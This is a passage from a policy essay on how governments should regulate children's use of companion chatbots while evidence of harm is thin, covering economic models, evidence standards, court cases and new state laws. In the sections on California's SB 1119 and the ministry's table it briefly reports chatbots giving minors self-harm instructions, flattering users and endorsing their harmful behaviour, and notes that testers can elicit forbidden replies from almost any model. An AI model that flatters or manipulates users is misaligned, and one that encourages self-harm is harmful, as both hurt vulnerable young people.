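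The prospect of better evidence does not always favor caution today, either. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modeled a product that people consume in two periods and that may turn out to be toxic as it builds up. People who expect to learn more can consume freely now and adjust later. But they also face a more uncertain future, because the news may be very bad, which is a reason to consume less now. When nothing stops people from cutting back later, the second effect reliably outweighs the first only if their prudence, meaning their tendency to save against an uncertain future, is more than twice their aversion to risk. In a numerical example, the prospect of better information cut present consumption from 10 units to 4 under one set of preferences and increased it under another.

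According to Gollier and colleagues, estimates of people's risk aversion varied too widely to settle which case applies. Their model fits a rule on daily hours, where a child's use at 13 adds to her use at 14, better than a rule that covers successive cohorts. In *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, Gollier and Treich (2003) likewise examine when economic theory supports the precautionary principle, the idea that lack of certainty should not delay protection against serious harm.

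### When evidence requires exposure

The usual argument for waiting assumes that information arrives while the government waits. Miller and Lad (1984), in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions*, pointed out that this may be false. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil beneath a wilderness, where nobody can find out how much there is without some development. In such cases, the usual argument no longer holds.

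Suppose that evidence on the product with a 20% chance of harm can come only from children who use it. Banning it for all 25 years then gains nothing. If the regulator allows it for five years and then follows the evidence, the first cohorts lose 5 million units in expectation, but later ones gain 16 million, a net gain of 11 million. In this model, allowing the product at first is therefore better than banning it, even though its probability of harm is twice the break-even level.

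*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a general formula. In its two-period model, a government discovers harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it equals the share of people who adopt the technology. If the government can reverse adoption, full adoption is best when p, the probability that the technology is harmful, is below (1 + δ)B/(H + δB), where B is the benefit, H is the harm and δ is the weight on the second period. (The 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) If B is 1, H is 10 and δ is 0.95, the threshold rises from 10% without learning to about 18%. If adoption is irreversible, immediate full adoption is best only when p is below about 5%, and partial adoption is best from there until p reaches about 12%.

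A small rollout can be informative, because the precision of a survey or trial depends mainly on the number of children in each group and hardly at all on their share of the population. This weakens the case for full adoption, which rests on the assumption that a small rollout yields little information. If 5% of each cohort can settle the question, the loss from the study falls from 5 million units to 0.25 million, and the net gain rises from 11 million to 15.75 million. Universal use might not even answer the question, because it would leave no comparison group. The need to learn from exposure therefore usually supports a study rather than a general release.

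Harms that appear only when nearly everyone uses a product are an exception. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, notes that social interactions can make a program work differently at full scale than in a small experiment. If most of a girl's friends confide in chatbots, she may have fewer people to confide in, even if she never uses one. A study that gave chatbots to one child in 20 would not detect this effect.

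Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume instead that society learns about the risks over time, and find that adoption should then be gradual. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning and recommend a cap on how fast a technology may spread, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Of the policies they compare that give the best worst-case guarantee, this is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. Their model allows for a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed, and exposing more children would not reveal that kind of harm any sooner.

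Adults posing as children can find a companion chatbot's dangerous replies without exposing any child. Regulators can learn whether these chatbots affect depression at 25 only by studying people who used them when young, but those people could live in another country. A small country could ban companion chatbots and learn from neighbors that allow them, though if every country did this, none would learn about the long-term effects.

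### When nobody knows p or H

For companion chatbots, p and H are guesses. The break-even probability makes the problem somewhat easier, because the regulator has to judge only whether p is above or below it. If B is 1 and H is between 5 and 20, the break-even probability is between 5% and 20%. A regulator who is confident that p is above 20% or below 5% can decide without refining the estimates. If p is between those figures, the model can't determine whether to act.

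A method called minimax regret does not require a value for p. The statistician Leonard Savage first suggested it in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has applied it to choices between treatments. A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the policy the regulator would have chosen knowing the truth. Manski recommends the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, the regret is one unit for each child denied a safe product and nine for each child who uses a harmful one.

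| Share of each cohort allowed to use the product | Yearly regret if it is harmful | Yearly regret if it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 million |
| 10% | 0.9 million | 0.9 million |
| 50% | 4.5 million | 0.5 million |
| All | 9 million | 0 |

The largest possible regret is smallest when 10% of children have access. In general, this share is the largest possible gain divided by the sum of the largest possible gain and the largest possible loss, here 1/(1 + 9). In this model the share equals B/H, the same number as the break-even probability. Manski calls splitting the children this way diversification, and compares it to an investor spreading money across several assets.

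Diversification by itself achieves little here, since it lowers the largest possible regret only from the 1 million units of a total ban to 0.9 million. Most of its value comes from the comparison group it creates. It replaces a guess about p, the probability of harm, with a guess about the worst case, so if H could be as high as 20, the share of children given access falls to 5%. It also ignores any good evidence on p. If p were known to be 1%, giving access to only 10% of children would forgo an expected 0.81 million units a year.

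Manski extends the method to successive cohorts, recalculating the share as results come in. In one invented example, patients on the standard treatment for a deadly disease live an average of 3.5 of the next five years, and nothing is known about a new drug. In the first year, 30% of patients receive the new drug. The share then goes to 28%, 35%, 50% and 98%, and reaches 100% once the full five-year results are in. It dips at first because the deaths on the new drug rule out the most hopeful possibility, even though fewer patients die on it than on the old one.

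For actual drug approval, Manski proposes a renewable license to sell a limited quantity while a trial runs long enough to measure the real outcome. The regulator would raise or lower the limit as evidence arrived. Each cohort gets the allocation that looks best on current knowledge, so none makes a sacrifice for the next. Participants in the 5% study of a product with a 20% chance of harm do make such a sacrifice, since each has an expected loss of one unit.

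Many people dislike deliberately treating similar children differently. Manski acknowledges this objection and replies that a lottery treats everyone equally beforehand, because all have the same chance, though not afterward. That defense applies only if there is a lottery. If a company could sell a companion chatbot to a tenth of 13-year-olds, the places would go to those whose parents applied first or paid most, and these children would probably differ from the rest in ways that also affect their mental health. Manski expects the same problem with drugs sold under a limited license, so he proposes keeping a randomized trial running alongside the sales.

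## How much evidence is enough to act

The break-even probability is the likelihood of harm above which restricting a product becomes the better choice. Regulators still have to decide what counts as evidence of that likelihood and who has to produce it. Two bodies can read similar research and reach opposite recommendations because they answer those questions differently.

Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three sets of American guidance on social media and adolescent health. Only 16.6% of the 355 cited studies they classified used methods that could plausibly support a causal claim. Although the mix of methods was similar across the three, the US Surgeon General's office called for policies that further limit children's access, while the National Academies, which advise the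 government on science, cautioned against strict age limits.

The National Academies concluded that research had not shown that social media changes adolescent health across the population, while the Surgeon General's office concluded that research had not shown that the platforms were safe enough. Both conclusions can be right because they answer different questions. The burden of proof only partly explains the difference, because the National Academies also took more care over limitations and contrary findings. The Surgeon General's office cited one study as evidence that self-harm content can normalize self-harm, but left out its finding that users also supported each other.

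### Proof of cause before restriction

The most demanding standard lets a government restrict a product only after research shows that it causes harm. Researchers must rule out other explanations, usually with randomized trials. For example, unhappy teenagers may be more likely to seek out chatbots. The standard prevents burdensome rules that help nobody, but it leaves children exposed to the risk while proof is missing. Under this standard, doctors could have kept prescribing DES to pregnant women until 1971.

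Drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale in Europe and many other places, so their makers have to do the scientific work first. Companies can generally release a chatbot without such approval.

In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue that randomized trials are neither necessary nor sufficient to establish what social media does to a society. Many trials ask existing users to stop for a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language app, to stop for a week. The users would keep most of their fluency, and a careless researcher would conclude that the app had taught them little. Trials that compare individuals can also miss effects that spread between people. When Facebook showed American users that others had voted, the message produced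 about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends.

These are reasons to think some trials understate an effect, but they are not evidence that the effect exists. The first problem is less serious for a new product, because researchers can still recruit children who have never used it. That opportunity is shrinking for chatbots, which most American teenagers have already used.

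Requiring proof that a product causes harm also gives companies a reason not to look for harm. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* describes companies citing a "lack of conclusive evidence" to delay regulation of products such as tobacco, flame retardants and social media.

### The European Commission's precautionary principle

The precautionary principle lets governments act before they have proof. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) limits its use to cases where officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation, as complete as possible, has left the risk too uncertain to determine. Politicians then judge whether society should accept the risk. They may decide to do nothing, or only to fund research.

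If they do act, the Commission expects the measure to meet six conditions:

- It is proportional to the level of protection the government has chosen, and does not aim at zero risk. A total ban is sometimes excessive and sometimes the only possible response.
- It treats comparable situations alike.
- It is consistent with measures in similar areas where the science is complete.
- It rests on a comparison of the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, including those that are not economic.
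- Officials review it as new scientific data arrive.
- It can assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

The last condition can shift the burden of proof to a manufacturer, but the Commission rejects this as a general rule and wants officials to decide case by case.

The Commission also discusses harms that appear ten or twenty years after exposure. It reasons that such risks can be reduced only at the time of exposure, so officials should count long-term effects when they judge whether quick action is proportional. A regulator worried that childhood exposure could cause depression at 25 faces this kind of risk. But the Commission sets no deadline for a measure. It would keep the measure as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high, so if the harm takes 12 years to appear, the measure could apply to a dozen yearly cohorts of children.

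### Article 5.7 and the duty to keep looking

World Trade Organization (WTO) law has a similar rule with a firmer duty to review. The SPS Agreement normally requires scientific evidence for measures that protect food safety and animal and plant health, but Article 5.7 allows a country to act provisionally when the evidence is insufficient. The article does not govern chatbots, but lawmakers could copy its design.

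In a 1999 dispute over Japanese fruit imports, the WTO Appellate Body read four requirements into the article, and a country that misses any of them breaks the rule. The scientific evidence must be insufficient, and the country must base its measure on the pertinent information available. To keep the measure, it must then seek the information needed for a more objective assessment of the risk and review the measure within a reasonable period.

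The WTO's Appellate Body decides case by case what counts as a "reasonable period" for reviewing a measure, partly by how hard the information needed is to obtain. Japan had required exporters to test their quarantine treatment separately on each variety of a fruit. It lost because the information it had collected did not address whether varieties respond differently. Its duty to review had existed only since January 1995, but the missing information was fairly easy to get, so Japan had already taken too long.

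By that reasoning, a rule on companion chatbots would need more than one timetable for gathering evidence. Researchers could learn within a year or two whether a chatbot's promises of lasting friendship make children more dependent on it, and a government that had not looked into this by then would have no excuse. Studying whether children who use these chatbots are more likely to be depressed at 25 would justify a much longer period.

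Lang (2008) asks what should happen when a country adopts a provisional measure and then neglects its duty to do the research. Striking down the measure would expose people to the risk because officials were slow, but merely ordering the research might let officials delay again.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is the best-known critic of the precautionary principle. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) concentrates on the strong form, which requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely and puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. He argues that because regulation also creates risks, the strong form forbids the product, the restriction and every compromise between them.

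Banning companion chatbots for under-16s might protect some children from dependence, but it might also take away a lonely child's only confidant or push her toward a product with weaker safeguards. Nobody has shown that either the chatbots or the ban is safe.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than missed gains, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. It is easier to picture a teenager dying after long conversations with a chatbot than a teenager feeling less lonely.

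The weak form of the precautionary principle holds only that a lack of certainty is no reason to put off protection. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) thinks no reasonable person could object to it. Critics argue that the principle is either trivial in this form or incoherent in its stronger form.

The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle but finds most replies to this dilemma inadequate. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, considers these:

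- Some defenders would apply the principle only when evidence of danger passes a fixed threshold. The contradiction returns if evidence that the restriction is dangerous passes it too.
- Per Sandin argues that each decision has a context that makes one danger the relevant one, such as infection when a surgeon prescribes antibiotics. Steel sees no justification for ignoring other plausible harms, such as antibiotic resistance. Holm, in *Reply to Sandin*, also maintains that the paradox survives attention to context.
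- Others hold that avoiding harm matters more than doing good. But a regulation is itself an act, so the duty to avoid harm would count against harmful regulations.
- Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases where nobody knows the probabilities, the precaution is cheap and certain to avert a catastrophe, and every alternative risks one. Steel replies that decisions of that kind are easy under almost any rule.

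Steel puts most weight on proportionality, which its defenders usually define too loosely. In his version, the standard used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. If a one-in-ten chance of serious harm is enough to restrict chatbots, then a one-in-ten chance that the restriction does equally serious harm is enough to reject it. Among the precautions that meet this condition, the regulator should prefer those with the fewest bad side effects.

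Sunstein's objection defeats an appeal to precaution that considers only the product's risks. It is much weaker against the Commission's version, which already requires officials to compare acting with not acting. That version is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, except that the Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations and accepts weaker proof. A regulator can restrict a product without contradiction after comparing the risks on both sides and stating how much extra weight children's health received.

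### Minimum viable evidence

The standards above apply whether a company helps or obstructs researchers. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Amy Orben and Nathan Matias propose a standard that takes the company's conduct into account. Orben led the study of sensitive ages for social media, and Matias runs a technology research lab at Cornell University.

According to the University of Cambridge, where Orben works, she and her colleagues want to break a cycle in which technology companies underfund safety research and leave the work to independent scientists who lack money and data. Causal evidence therefore arrives late, governments struggle to regulate without it, and companies have even less reason to pay for research.

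Under minimum viable evidence, policymakers and researchers decide how much evidence of harm they need before they begin testing interventions. They need less if a company obstructs independent research or conceals its own safety testing. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the level. Orben and Matias also want a public registry of reported harms, and they want tests of safer designs to run alongside the first studies of harm rather than after them.

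The lower standard of evidence applies to testing an intervention, which is a smaller step than banning a product. If a chatbot company refused to share its records, for example, a regulator might need only some worrying transcripts and survey answers from a few hundred children before testing a plainer conversational style in some schools. The test would produce evidence on whether the style mattered. The proposal offers much less support for a permanent nationwide ban.

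Secrecy is weak evidence of harm, because a company may withhold conversations to protect users' privacy or its own trade secrets. The better argument for the proposal is that it gives companies a reason to disclose data, since hiding it would no longer protect them. American courts similarly let a jury assume that evidence a party deliberately destroyed would have hurt that party's case. The incentive works only if companies would rather disclose data than face the tests. Because the panels would set the level, two panels could treat the same company differently unless they published their reasons.

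### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Researchers have had a similar debate about AI in general. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that evidence should guide policy but warn against demanding too much of it before regulating. They point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules. They also argue that requiring strong evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study or that companies have little reason to study. They think regulation should first aim to produce evidence, and they list 15 ways governments could do that.

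In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues respond to a different worry, that governments will base AI rules on speculation or hype. They want policy to rest on credible evidence and to help produce it faster, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to be more open, monitoring harms after release and protecting outside researchers.

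Both papers favor rules that make companies reveal more. They differ mainly on what a government should do about a serious risk while evidence is thin. Bommasani and colleagues worry more about badly founded rules, while Casper and colleagues worry more about waiting. For children, both sides could therefore support disclosure and study duties now, but a ban on use by a whole age group remains in dispute.

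### Is this another panic?

People have worried about young people and new media many times. Orben's *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020) opens with a 1941 study in which an American doctor judged more than half of the children she examined to be severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a pattern in which the public becomes alarmed, politicians ask scientists for answers, and scientists start over with little theory from studying the last technology. By the time they have good evidence, a newer technology has taken the public's attention.

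In her 2024 *Nature* review of Jonathan Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that years of research had found no associations between social media use and mental health, or only small or mixed ones, and that young people who already have problems may use the platforms more. She feared that alarm about phones would distract from other causes of distress. *The Case Against Social Media*, published in Haidt's newsletter *After Babel*, makes the opposing case in the form of a trial, drawing on surveys of parents, internal company documents and other testimony as well as academic studies.

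Past panics about new technologies are a reason to start with a low, but not zero, estimate of p, the probability that a new product is harmful. In many of those panics, researchers never established that the technology was harmless, because interest shifted elsewhere before they could. A companion chatbot also differs from radio, which played the same program to every listener, because it answers each child individually and can encourage her to come back.

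Orben's two papers both conclude that research on young people and technology arrives too late, whether or not the alarm is justified. Mansfield et al. (2025) similarly argue that researchers should fix the flaws of social media research before repeating them in studies of AI and children.

### The legal floor in the United States

When American lawmakers restrict speech, courts decide how much evidence the law needs, because the First Amendment protects speech. The amount depends mainly on what the law restricts.

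| Test | When it usually applies | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts protected speech because of its content | A compelling interest, a real problem and a narrowly drawn law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and no substantially greater burden on speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict protected speech | A reasonable ground on which lawmakers could have acted |

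In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to minors. California admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to children, and asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction. The majority applied strict scrutiny and refused. It found that the studies showed correlation at best, with small effects similar to those of cartoons, and held that "ambiguous proof will not suffice" because the state bore the risk of uncertainty. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the studies were strong enough for a legislature to rely on. Justice Alito agreed with the result but warned against assuming that a new medium affects children in the same way as older ones.

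*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025) concerned a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check visitors' ages. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny. States already had the power to keep such material from minors, and in 1968 the Court had upheld a ban on selling them sexual magazines without demanding scientific proof of harm. The 2025 majority treated the burden on adults as incidental to that power. The decision therefore gives little direct support to limits on ordinary conversation or social media posts, which minors have a right to see.

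### How courts treated the evidence in youth technology cases

Lower courts disagree about which of these precedents youth social media laws resemble. Federal judges struck down parental consent laws in Arkansas and Ohio in March and April 2025, both under strict scrutiny. In 2024, a judge in Utah had applied something close to the proof-of-cause standard, blocking that state's law partly because the state had not shown a clear causal link between social media and poor mental health in minors.

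Florida's law bars children under 14 from accounts on certain platforms with features it treats as addictive, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. In June 2025 a district judge assumed that the law had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for the state to meet than strict scrutiny, but still blocked it because he thought it burdened far more speech than necessary. In November an appeals court applied the same test, found that the law would probably survive, and let Florida enforce it while the case continued.

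The wording of a law also mattered in California. In September 2025 an appeals court mostly declined to block the state's limits on personalized feeds for minors, finding that whether a feed's algorithm expresses anything depends on facts about each platform. But it blocked a provision on displaying like counts, which it treated as a content-based restriction.

A law can also take effect before any court has fully weighed its evidence. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its age-check and parental consent law during an appeal, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. Litigation can last long enough for children to spend much of the period when they are exposed under a rule that judges later strike down, or without one that judges later uphold.

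How much evidence lawmakers need to regulate chatbots depends partly on whether courts treat chatbot output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI over her son's suicide, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question open. If the output is not speech, lawmakers could act on a reasonable prediction under rational basis review. If it is, a content-based ban would face the test that California failed in *Brown*, and minimum viable evidence would rarely be enough to pass. Rules on design or disclosure may face a lighter test, depending on how lawmakers write them.

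### Writing the standard down

Before results arrive, a regulator should publish how much evidence it will require to act, because afterward anyone who dislikes a finding can ask for more.

1. The standard itself. This names the harm, the ages concerned and how sure the regulator must be. A measure that is cheap and easy to reverse can rest on weaker evidence than a ban.
2. Who must meet it. The regulator says whether it must show harm or the company must show safety, and what happens if neither can. If the burden moves when a company withholds data, the statement says so in advance.
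3. What finding would change the decision. This names an outcome, a size of effect and a type of study, and covers results that would tighten the rule as well as those that would loosen it.

Different measures on the same product can have different standards. A health ministry considering companion chatbots might publish something like this.

| Measure | Evidence needed to act | Who must produce it | Finding that would change the decision |
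|---|---|---|---|
| Stop chatbots giving minors self-harm instructions | Repeatable tests in which the product gives them | The ministry shows the fault, and the company shows that it has fixed it | Independent tests of the current version find no such replies |
| Ban promises of lasting friendship to under-16s | An experiment in which the promises increase children's attachment, and a plausible route to dependence | The ministry, or the company if it withholds its records | A trial with about 3,100 children rules out a difference in dependence of 0.1 standard deviations |
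| Bar under-16s from companion chatbots | A published estimate that the probability of harm exceeds the break-even level, with lost benefits counted | The ministry | Users do no worse than similar non-users over several years |

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adolescents felt closer to the warmer chatbot. This meets the first half of the standard in the second row, but not the second half, which requires a route to dependence. The Replika trial was too small to justify lifting the measure in that row.

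The third row is the hardest to satisfy in either direction. A complete ban removes the comparison group, so the ministry would have to say in advance where it will find another. If it can name no study that could change its mind, nobody can meet its standard for lifting the ban.

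## Writing a provisional rule

A published standard of evidence has no legal force until a government writes it into a rule. More evidence will arrive after lawmakers have voted, so the rule must specify who will gather it and what will happen when it arrives. A provisional rule needs five parts to do this, illustrated here with the hypothetical ministry's ban on chatbots that promise lasting friendship to under-16s.

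1. A stated reason. The ministry records the harm it fears, its evidence, and the step it is unsure about, which here is whether closeness to a chatbot leads to dependence. A reviewer in 2030 would know to check that step.
2. A narrow object. The rule covers a product, a feature or an age group, and no more than the reason supports. A narrow rule costs less if it proves mistaken, and it leaves more children outside it for comparison.
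3. A duty to collect evidence. The rule names who must run or pay for the study. Otherwise each agency can assume that another is doing it.
4. A body able to revise the rule. This may be a regulator or a minister, and it needs the power to loosen the rule as well as tighten it. If only the legislature can act, a finding may wait years for parliamentary time while new cohorts pass through the exposure window.
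5. A trigger for revision. This can be a date, a trial result or an event, such as a company withdrawing the feature everywhere.

### A product, a feature or a duty of care

A government worried about companion chatbots can ban the product for children, ban some of its features, or impose a duty of care. Under a duty of care, a company must take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm but chooses the steps itself.

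Banning one feature of a product can be better than banning the whole product. Suppose a chatbot gives each child 1 unit of benefit and, if it is harmful, does 10 units of harm. The regulator puts the probability of harm at 15%. Allowing the chatbot has an expected loss of 0.5 units per child, so a full ban is better than no rule. Now suppose that the chatbot's promises of friendship account for a tenth of the benefit and six-tenths of the harm. Without them, the chatbot gives 0.9 units of benefit and might do 4 units of harm, for an expected gain of 0.3 units per child. Banning only the promises is therefore the best of the three policies.

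The example works only if removing the feature also removes the harm. If the harm comes from hours spent away from friends, a plainer chatbot that children use just as much will do the same damage. Companies can also invent features faster than lawmakers can list them.

The main advantage of a duty of care is that it covers new features automatically. But companies may not learn what the duty requires until a court decides a case, and cautious ones may shut children out altogether. The duty also produces little evidence, because each company may change something different without telling anyone.

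Members of Congress disagree about which approach to take. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for a company's chatbot to engage in sexually explicit conduct with them or solicit self-harm. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026), but it had not become law by the end of October. Another Senate committee has advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* contrasts them with a House package that several senators called "toothless". On social media, the House and Senate mainly disagree about the duty of care, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026).

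Civil liberties groups object to several of these bills. Some told Congress that the GUARD Act's language is too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a separate federal bill, the CHATBOT Act. In the group's *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that Congress should not make one choice for all parents.

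*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), from the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that many bills copy ineffective rules from social media, including age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. She also fears that the nearly 100 state bills introduced will create a patchwork that complicates compliance without protecting children. Her approach is sound for documented harms such as self-harm instructions, but for harms that take years to appear it amounts to waiting, because nobody can document them yet.

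### California's three bills

California has considered all three approaches since 2025, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes. SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires companion chatbot companies to maintain a protocol for conversations about suicide. A company that knows a user is a minor must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the child to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

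AB 1064, from the same year, would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or violence. Newsom vetoed it, writing that restrictions so broad might unintentionally become a total ban. His worry was reasonable, because a determined tester can get a forbidden reply from almost any language model, which makes nearly every chatbot "capable" of one. Supporters who think a company unable to prevent such replies should not sell to children are arguing for a ban, and lawmakers who agree should defend the bill as a ban.

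Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure, but dropped it after other child safety groups objected. A ballot measure would have been a poor way to make a provisional rule, because California's legislature needs voters' approval to amend a law they have passed, unless the measure itself allows otherwise.

SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, became law in September 2026, and most of its duties begin on July 1, 2027. The text, as published by CalMatters (2026), combines several kinds of rule:

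- Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- For children, the chatbot's memory of past conversations and its push notifications are off by default. Sessions last at most an hour, and total use is at most two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings.
- Companies must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have emotions, encouraging children to rely on it for emotional support, or flattering them excessively.
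- Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can sue.

An earlier draft also contained a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk of harm to minors. Legislators removed it.

The law is fairly narrow in scope, because it leaves chatbots available and lets parents adjust the limits. It does much worse on the other parts of a provisional rule. Its only formal findings concern the confidentiality of audits, so it doesn't explain why the limit is two hours rather than one or four. The committee's analysis does give reasons for regulating flattery, citing a Stanford study in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did, and one conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to repair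 a quarrel. But that evidence is about users in general. It remains uncertain whether flattery harms a 13-year-old's development, and the law doesn't require anyone to find out.

The June draft would have required companies to consider data from actual use and how risks differ by age. It would also have required the attorney general to publish yearly recommendations for policymakers. The final law dropped both requirements but kept independent audits of compliance. No agency can adjust the two-hour limit, and the law doesn't require the legislature to review it by a set date or in response to new findings.

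The California Chamber of Commerce and four other business groups opposed an early draft of SB 1119. The Chamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) urged legislators to learn from SB 243 first. It also argued that companies can't predict what would cause severe emotional harm to a "reasonable child" when the law covers everyone up to 18. The second objection is stronger, and the final wording still uses "reasonable child." Waiting would have made sense only if someone had been studying SB 243's effects on children, but that law's main source of data is a yearly report to the state's suicide prevention office.

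SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion has no delayed start date, but the replacement duties begin in July 2027, so there may be a six-month gap. California has shown that it can revise a chatbot law within a year, but it did so because of political pressure and lawsuits, before anyone could know whether the reminders worked.

### New York's list of features

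New York chose to ban features in S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, and which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) lists twelve kinds of feature that companies may not offer to minors. Several concern immediate dangers, such as promoting self-harm or encouraging secrecy. Others concern how the chatbot talks to the child. It may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, claim a personal relationship with the child, present outputs as its own opinions, flatter, or ask unprompted about the child's emotions. It also may not use personal information that the child shared more than twelve hours earlier.

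The list is narrow, but the law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, whether or not anyone sells it as a companion. It exempts tools for research or technical help only if they cannot discuss anything else. The law therefore covers a general assistant that a 13-year-old uses for algebra. If she told it she was anxious about exams, it could not retain that information the next day.

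The Business Council of New York State said in a May memo that the bill would effectively ban minors from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The memo preceded the final amendments, and companies could comply by offering children a plainer version. But penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a company unsure what is prohibited may prefer to exclude minors. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that several categories are broad or undefined, which makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behavior. One example is "flattery". California prohibits only praise that is excessive for the context and requires only reasonable measures to prevent it, while New York's text has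 neither qualification.

New York's attorney general can add to the rule any design feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, but cannot remove a listed one. If a trial found that the twelve-hour limit on memory helped nobody, the legislature would have to repeal it. According to the New York State Senate, the sponsor, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, drew on current research and worked with the attorney general's office and Common Sense Media. The research does not appear in the law, and nobody has a duty to update it.

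| Law | Object | Duty to study effects on children | Who can revise it without new legislation | Trigger for revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California | Companion chatbots | None | Nobody | None |
| SB 1119, California | Companion chatbots' defaults and behavior | Companies assess risks before release, but nobody studies the law's effects | Nobody | None |
| S9051B, New York | Twelve features of most conversational AI | None | The attorney general, who can add features | None |

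McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to word state rules to exempt some key products. A narrow rule is useful only if it covers the products that pose the risk. SB 243 leaves out video game characters and standalone voice devices. If children can have the same conversations with these products, some will switch to them.

China calls its rules on human-like AI "interim." Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that required a guardian's consent before minors used AI for emotional companionship, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The label does not make a rule provisional in the sense used here. For example, China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI have no end date.

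### School restrictions

The two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. Education Week reported that New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and that Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

Schools are a good place for a provisional rule. Harm to learning can show within a semester, as it did in the Turkish trial, and schools already test their students every year. A district can also change its own policy without waiting for a state legislature. New York City's ban does not cover high schools, but older students are a poor comparison group for younger ones. The city would learn more by letting some middle schools, chosen by lottery, use a tutor like the hint-based one in the Turkish trial.

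Calling a policy a moratorium implies that it will end, but a district still has to decide what would end it. It could commit to lifting the restriction for a particular tool if students in the trial schools scored no worse on an unaided test after a year. Neither restriction covers the phone a child uses at home, so the districts could at most learn about classroom use of AI.

### The antidepressant warning

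Regulators have more experience with provisional measures on medicines. In October 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered antidepressants to carry a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, about suicidal behavior in children and adolescents. The agency had pooled 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those taking an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide.

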